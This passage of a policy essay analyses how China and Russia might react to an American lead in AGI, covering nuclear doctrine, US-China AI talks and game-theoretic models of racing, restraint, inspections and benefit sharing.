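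In 2024 China set up a 344 billion yuan fund for its chip industry, nearly six times as large as the national AI fund it created the following January. The difference also suggests that Beijing worries a great deal about relying on foreign suppliers. It might worry because it expects the AI race to be decisive, or simply because America has been cutting off its supply of chips since 2022.

### Whether Chinese leaders believe in AGI

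China's clearest official reference to AGI is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. In the same sentence, the Politburo called for attention to the risks. At a study session two years later, Xi Jinping stressed self-reliance and practical applications.

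Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, has come to doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. In an August 2025 *New York Times* essay, he and Selina Xu argued that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI while China concentrated on applying the technology it had. If so, China may be less likely to see an American project as a mortal threat, as MAIM assumes it would.

But Chinese scientists who doubt American methods can still take AGI seriously. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, describes scientists who think language models alone will not produce general intelligence and who favour other routes, including systems modelled on the brain. Such scientists might tell their government not to worry about an American language model while agreeing that AGI would matter enormously. Some Chinese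 executives are less sceptical. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that superintelligence was the final goal.

Some senior figures in China also fear losing control of AI. In 2024 *The Economist* described a debate among the Chinese elite in which respected scientists, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, warned of catastrophic risks. That July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. This is indirect evidence that some leaders take very powerful AI seriously, but they could want to supervise AI at home without believing that America is about to build a superintelligence.

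The stronger models of 2026 may have increased Chinese concern. About five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the agenda included the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models. The timing is consistent with Chinese concern, but Washington had its own reasons to want talks. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans were the ones afraid of losing the race.

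### What Russia says

In September 2017 Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI "will become the ruler of the world", a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still discussing nine years later in *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI*. Putin went on to say that a monopoly would be undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader, but people who quote him often leave this out. The remark shows that he connected AI with world power early on, but it is weak evidence of what he would do if another country took the lead.

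Putin's statements about AI in 2026 were mixed. According to separate RT reports, he said in August that he was not afraid of threats from AI and in October that the world needed to agree on rules in good time. In November, RT reported, he told a Moscow conference that AI could become an even more powerful tool for doing harm, including in war, and proposed a new national strategy running to 2036. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) describes his plan to spread AI throughout the economy. The ten-year strategy suggests that Putin does not expect the contest to end within months, though he may hope to reassure Russians that they still have time.

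Alimov's complaint is closer to a fear of monopoly. He said that technology and resources were becoming concentrated in a "narrow circle of states and corporations", and that unilateral sanctions were widening the divide. He was describing exclusion, which Russia already experiences, not a future attack on its nuclear forces.

### Nuclear doctrine

Russia's written nuclear doctrine is more specific about what Russia might not tolerate. The version Putin approved in November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack, or to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. It also allows their use after enemy action against important state or military facilities if losing them would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.

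A rival's lead in AI does not by itself meet any of these conditions. Using AI to disable Russian nuclear command could meet the last one, even if the attacker fired no missile. Russia could also interpret "critically threatens" broadly, and it wrote the doctrine partly to frighten its opponents. The doctrine is therefore better evidence of what Russia wants others to fear than of when it would use nuclear weapons.

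China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. If sincere, the promise rules out a nuclear strike on an American AI project, but not sabotage or conventional attacks. China's leaders could abandon the promise if they thought they were about to lose their ability to retaliate.

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report that the three also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and made no arms-control commitments. In *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin*, Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026) judged the summit more symbolic than substantive. Putin said the leaders had discussed threats from AI, according to *Parlamentskaya Gazeta*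 (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper.

### The state of US-China talks

The United States and China now have a formal dialogue on AI. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade in September. During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next session due in November.

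The American and Chinese governments announced their dialogue on AI under different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). That difference is harmless, but another is more important. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it (Liu, 2026). Either government could later accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other never thought it had made.

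Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel could be valuable if AI agents from one country attacked a company in the other without being ordered to. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

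Bessent later reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human decision. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding could reduce the danger of an accidental war, but it would not restrain a president who ordered an attack on a rival's data centres, because a human would have made the decision.

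The talks have not produced an agreement to slow down. Both presidents rejected calls from the American technology industry to do so, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists assessing the May summit saw uncertain promise in the new channels. A centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, calling the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Both views are reasonable, since the two governments have made it easier to talk about an accident but have so far done little to reduce the fear that one of them will win.

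### A confident follower or an alarmed rival

This evidence could mean that Beijing is a confident fast follower, one that lets someone else pay for the first breakthrough, copies it cheaply and tries to gain more from using it. China has stayed within months of the frontier this way, and its adoption targets suit the strategy. Its few orders for Nvidia's H200 chip also fit this reading. *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit* (Cole, 2026) reports that William Yang of the International Crisis Group thought China probably left Shenzhen "feeling confident", though he was talking about diplomacy in general. A confident follower would have little reason to attack a project it planned to copy.

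On the other reading, Beijing is becoming alarmed and has good reason to hide it. The Chinese government said in its 2019 defence white paper that the country faced risks from "technology surprise" and a growing technological generation gap. Since then it has expanded its nuclear arsenal and told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Its reluctance to buy American chips could be preparation for a complete cutoff. Analysts interviewed by Frank Andrews for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

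The first reading fits the public evidence somewhat better. Most of the signs of alarm have ordinary explanations, and China began expanding its arsenal before the recent progress in AI. But Chinese leaders' confidence would depend on China's ability to follow American progress, and that strategy could fail within months if American companies stopped releasing their best models, protected them from copying and used them to automate AI research. Chinese leaders could then become alarmed even if their view of American intentions had not changed.

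### Signs that would tell them apart

Official speeches would sound much the same under either reading, so it is more useful to watch for behaviour that would be damaging or pointless for a state confident that it can follow rather than lead.

| What to watch | If China is a confident follower | If its alarm is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | It favours Chinese chips and leaves some foreign ones unbought | It buys, rents or smuggles all it can, whatever the cost to Chinese chipmakers |
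| Computing power | Many companies and industries share it | The state moves much of it into one or two secure projects |
| Messages to Washington | General complaints about monopoly | Private warnings about particular projects |
| Position in the talks | Exchanges about accidents and testing | Urgent demands for limits or inspections, with an offer to accept them too |
| Espionage | Spies mainly copy models and methods | They also seek access to power and cooling systems, which is useful mainly for sabotage |
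| Nuclear forces | Expansion continues at its earlier pace | More weapons go on alert, or more submarines go to sea, as the AI gap widens |

Any one of these signs could be misleading. A confident government might concentrate its computing power just to save money, and nuclear forces might go on alert because of Taiwan. Several such changes soon after an American breakthrough would be much stronger evidence, particularly if they disrupted the adoption plans that China has promoted heavily.

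Chips take months to buy and install, so a rush to acquire them would show that Beijing was worried but still expected to have time to catch up. If it stopped trying and began moving its leaders and weapons to safety, it might already have decided that it could not catch up. A private warning from Beijing about a specific project, with a deadline, would be the easiest sign to understand, but American officials would still have to decide whether it was a bluff.

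## Ways to make an attack less tempting

A government that received such a warning could try to make an attack less appealing. In his chapter of the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the options into three approaches: protecting AI projects so that an attack would probably fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival that the outcome will be tolerable if it doesn't attack.

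### Protect, threaten or reassure

Protection includes cyber and air defences, hiding or hardening data centres, and keeping spare capacity elsewhere. It works without anyone having to believe a promise, because the defences are already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. But the state has to pay for them in advance, and the rival can attack whatever is still exposed. Defences also do less to discourage cheap attacks, since a rival may try a cyberattack that costs almost nothing even if it will probably fail. Spreading data centres among allies adds spare capacity but also creates targets abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may become more interested in data centres as a way to harm rivals.

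Threatening retaliation takes fewer resources, at least until a state has to carry out the threat. The United States and China already have forces that could punish a large attack, but neither could believably threaten nuclear war over a small or deniable one. Mueller mentions that a state could make its threats more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, which would make an attack more likely to escalate. Supporters of MAIM, the proposal to deter monopoly attempts by threatening sabotage, recommend keeping such targets away from civilians so that attacks would kill fewer people.

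Reassurance makes peace look better to a rival. Leaders may choose a very risky war if peace looks worse, as Japan's did in 1941. To reassure a rival, a state could share technology, be more open about its research or deliberately leave its projects vulnerable. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, because foreigners can nearly always find some action that fits their existing suspicions. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This is hard when companies need investors, and harder now that American documents call every AI system "super intelligence".

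These approaches can work against each other. In the earlier examples, where ruin was as bad as nuclear war, an attack looked worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war was below the chance of ruin multiplied by the chance that the attack worked. Protection lowers the chance that an attack works, and reassurance lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of ruin. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when a policy affects both.

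| What the leading state does | Rival's estimate of ruin | Chance an attack works | Attack looks worthwhile if the chance of nuclear war is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Hardens its data centres | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Hardens them, and the rival suspects a monopoly attempt | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Leaves them deliberately vulnerable | 25% | 80% | 20% |

Hardening against attack loses more than half its benefit if the rival takes it as a sign that the leader now feels safe enough to seek a monopoly. If the leader instead makes itself more vulnerable, the rival's fear halves but an attack becomes twice as likely to work, so in this example the rival is as tempted as before.

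A rival that sees data centres being hardened may want to attack before the work is finished. If the project is vulnerable, the rival can wait, but only while it expects the project to stay vulnerable. Mueller doubts that the United States could easily ensure this lasting vulnerability, since its AI industry is large, has plenty of spare capacity and belongs to several private companies.

Some measures largely avoid the conflict. Being able to identify an attacker helps under all three approaches, and most ways of protecting a data centre don't help anyone invade another country. But the rival may worry less about what the defences can do than about the project they protect.

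### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy relies mainly on protection. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" a first strike doesn't have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry similarly resilient, and to get better at countering new weapons that rivals develop with AI. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, while keeping as many options open as possible. It doesn't try to win the AI race or slow it down.

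*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog's critique of the strategy, says that a country relying on sprinting to AGI instead has to assume it will get there first, gain the benefits quickly, avoid being attacked on the way, keep its advantage and cope with the disruption at home. If each assumption had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all five would hold about a third of the time. A strategy that doesn't need all five is therefore attractive even to someone who finds each one plausible.

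According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad. The critique's most serious objection is that AI might improve itself too quickly for this to work. If a rival produced a new kind of weapon every month and each countermeasure took a year, trying to endure the transition would only postpone defeat.

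To survive, though, a country mainly needs to keep enough nuclear weapons safe to retaliate, and it can do this without countering every new weapon. Decoys and dispersal can help even against a technically superior opponent. Rideout could therefore do more to protect a country's independence than its trade or influence. But it would not be enough if AI could quickly defeat a nuclear deterrent. In that case, the country would have needed to stop or limit the rival's project earlier.

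The critique also doubts that the strategy is relatively cheap, as Frelinger and Mueller describe it, because hardening, spare capacity and new agencies cost money and may slow research. Some of this spending could still help a country compete, since RAND's work on resilience counts managing large-scale AI risks as one of five races between countries, alongside developing AGI and putting AI to use in the economy. But companies may be reluctant to pay for defences that mostly benefit everyone else.

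Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the United States, but Rideout would do more to prevent war if China adopted it too. American resilience makes a Chinese attack less likely to succeed, but China would also have less reason to attack if its own forces were resilient. The United States would then have to tolerate Chinese submarines, decoys and mobile missiles that made the American lead in AI less useful. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar limit on their power in 1972, when they signed a treaty restricting missile defences and so left themselves open to each other's retaliation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

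### Promising not to attack

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr suggests that, in addition to building resilience, the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not expect it to subjugate them. It would collect as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

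Mazarr's strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, centres on making the whole of society harder to disrupt. That means better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice in keeping essential services running when systems fail. He gives this so much weight because he expects many separate dangers, such as a terrorist designing a pathogen or an AI escaping control, rather than one sudden shift in power.

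A promise not to attack matters most when a government thinks it is about to lose its independence, but a government in that position is unlikely to keep a promise it made in calmer times. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust between Washington and Beijing for promises to solve the problem, and sees them as a basis for further steps. His main reply is that AI will probably advance too gradually for leaders to face that situation.

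If he is wrong, better intelligence could make matters worse by giving a frightened government clear evidence that it is losing. His advice not to fall behind is also easier for the United States to follow than for Russia. Two countries that both tried to follow it could end up racing each other.

### Making military AI recognisable

Governments might be less suspicious if they could tell military AI from civilian AI. In the RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to set standards for distinguishing the two. Members would put verifiable digital marks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and networks, and make the systems' decisions easier for people to inspect. Auditors would check compliance. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to buy its military technology.

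Vaynman and Volpe point out that policy has created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Foreign observers could then tell the two apart, although neither country had made the change for that purpose.

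Companies might join for commercial reasons. Governments buy a lot of AI and can refuse suppliers that don't meet the standards. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

The cartel would be least likely to survive when states needed it most. Vaynman and Volpe say it depends on nobody gaining a massive advantage by reaching AGI first, and on any secret lead being small and brief. Otherwise the temptation to cheat could be too great for anyone to join. A mark on a drone's software also gives no information about a training run that might produce superintelligence. The cartel could still prevent some false alarms about ordinary military AI, but countries outside it might see it as a shared monopoly.

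### When two rivals can hold back

A rival has less reason to attack a project that is not racing towards a monopoly. Whether two states can both hold back depends on what each would gain by racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Racing is dangerous even for a state that wins, because the state might provoke a war, lose control of its AI, or give too much power to whoever runs it. In their example, a state gets the following payoffs.

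| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

If t is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t). Holding back is better whenever t is above one in nine, so the states need very little trust. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough.

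Someone who expects a safe victory therefore sees a different game from someone who expects a disaster. *The Hopium Wars* takes the most pessimistic view and calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. A state that believed this would have no reason to race even if its rival were racing.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could race despite knowing the dangers. Suppose the United States thinks building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A state concerned only with its own survival would build it. If an agreement cut the risk of China building it below 10%, the same state would hold back.

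In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by spending less effort on safety. One of them is certain to get AGI first. The model uses four quantities:

- A is what AGI is worth to the country that gets it first.
- B is what it is worth to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the normal pace gets there first if its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5.
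- c is the expected harm that each country suffers if either of them accelerates.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. Accelerating alone raises that chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The extra chance of winning is then worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows what each country can expect when the shared danger is below 24 and when it is above 24.

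| Shared danger (c) | Country's choice | Rival keeps to the normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal pace | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| 30 | Normal pace | 60 | 6 |
| 30 | Accelerate | 54 | 30 |

When c is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. When c is 30, each would prefer the normal pace if it could count on the other to keep to it, but it would need to be more than 80% sure (24 divided by 30). Katzke and Futerman's example requires far less trust, though restraint is possible in both games.

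Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds. Restraint is easier when safer development brings large benefits in the meantime and a breakthrough is unlikely in any one round. With c at 10 and a 10% chance of a breakthrough each round, the normal pace would have to yield about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone to make restraint worthwhile. With a 50% chance, the normal pace would have to yield 14 more. An agreement that worked while AGI seemed distant could therefore collapse as AGI got closer.

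The RAND model leaves out attacks and assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If instead one thinks c is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will accelerate and the second, expecting this, will have to follow. A country may therefore do more to encourage restraint by persuading its rival that the shared danger is real than by promising to be careful.

### Whether inspections could supply the trust

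Even imperfect inspections can reduce some suspicion. Suppose that a country starts out 50% sure that its rival is keeping to an agreement. If inspectors would catch nine out of ten violations and never raise a false alarm, a clean report should make the country 91% sure, which is above the 80% threshold in the previous example. If they would catch only half, a clean report would leave it 67% sure. To pass the threshold, inspectors would need to catch more than three quarters of violations.

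Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work well enough if they concentrated on superintelligence and left ordinary AI alone. They suggest combining satellite images, whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips. A state could protect its military secrets by training frontier AI at sites its armed forces don't use. Vaynman and Volpe are much more doubtful, because they think inspecting AI would expose too many secrets.

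Ordinary companies are now automating AI research, so Katzke and Futerman's proposal would probably work better if it limited the largest training sites than if it judged projects by their purpose. It would also leave the threat of force in place, since they expect states to comply partly because breaking the agreement could start a war.

Governments could prepare such limits before they are willing to adopt them. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* recommends studying defences that AI would make possible and drawing lessons from American and Soviet arms control, so that leaders have workable plans if they change their minds late in the race. This preparation takes few resources, but the countries might need months of inspections to build trust, and by then they might not have enough time.

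### Whether the winner would share

The leading state could instead offer its rival a share of the benefits. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept American rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He hopes this deal would also discourage a last-minute attack.

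Sharing the winner's gains would reduce the incentive to race. In the RAND example with c at 10, suppose the winner promised to hand over 32 of its 100. If both countries were certain that the winner would keep this promise, each would do better to hold back once it was about 48% sure that the other would too. But if they thought the winner was only 50% likely to keep it, accelerating would again be the better choice whatever the rival did.

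China would have good reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's offer, because even an American president who meant it could not bind the next one. This is an example of the commitment problem. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give the few people who controlled it great power at home, so they might be able to ignore the government that had made the promise.

The United States did not keep a similar promise to its closest ally. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full nuclear collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries chose to end it. In August 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with other countries. Many of its members did not know about the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

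Washington also offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, an international authority would have taken control of nuclear technology, and the United States would have destroyed its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, and the plan failed.

A joint project between America and China would aim to give both countries the AI at the same time. But the host country could still seize the data centre, and either country could use what its scientists had learned to run a secret project. Mueller suggests that a multinational project might reassure China even if China was not a member, provided America's partners seemed likely to restrain America. The partners would need real control, such as the ability to shut down computers on their own territory, which Washington might not give them.

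Benefits are more believable if the rival receives them before the breakthrough and the leader can't easily take them back. Mueller recommends rewards that continue only while both sides behave, but these work only as long as the leader still wants something from the rival. Beijing would value chips already running in Chinese data centres more than a promise of future access, and nuclear forces that could survive an attack more than a promise of non-interference. Giving the rival a copy of the leader's best model would be the most direct way to prevent a monopoly. But the rival would also gain a better tool for attacking the leader, and a second government would then have to keep the AI under control.
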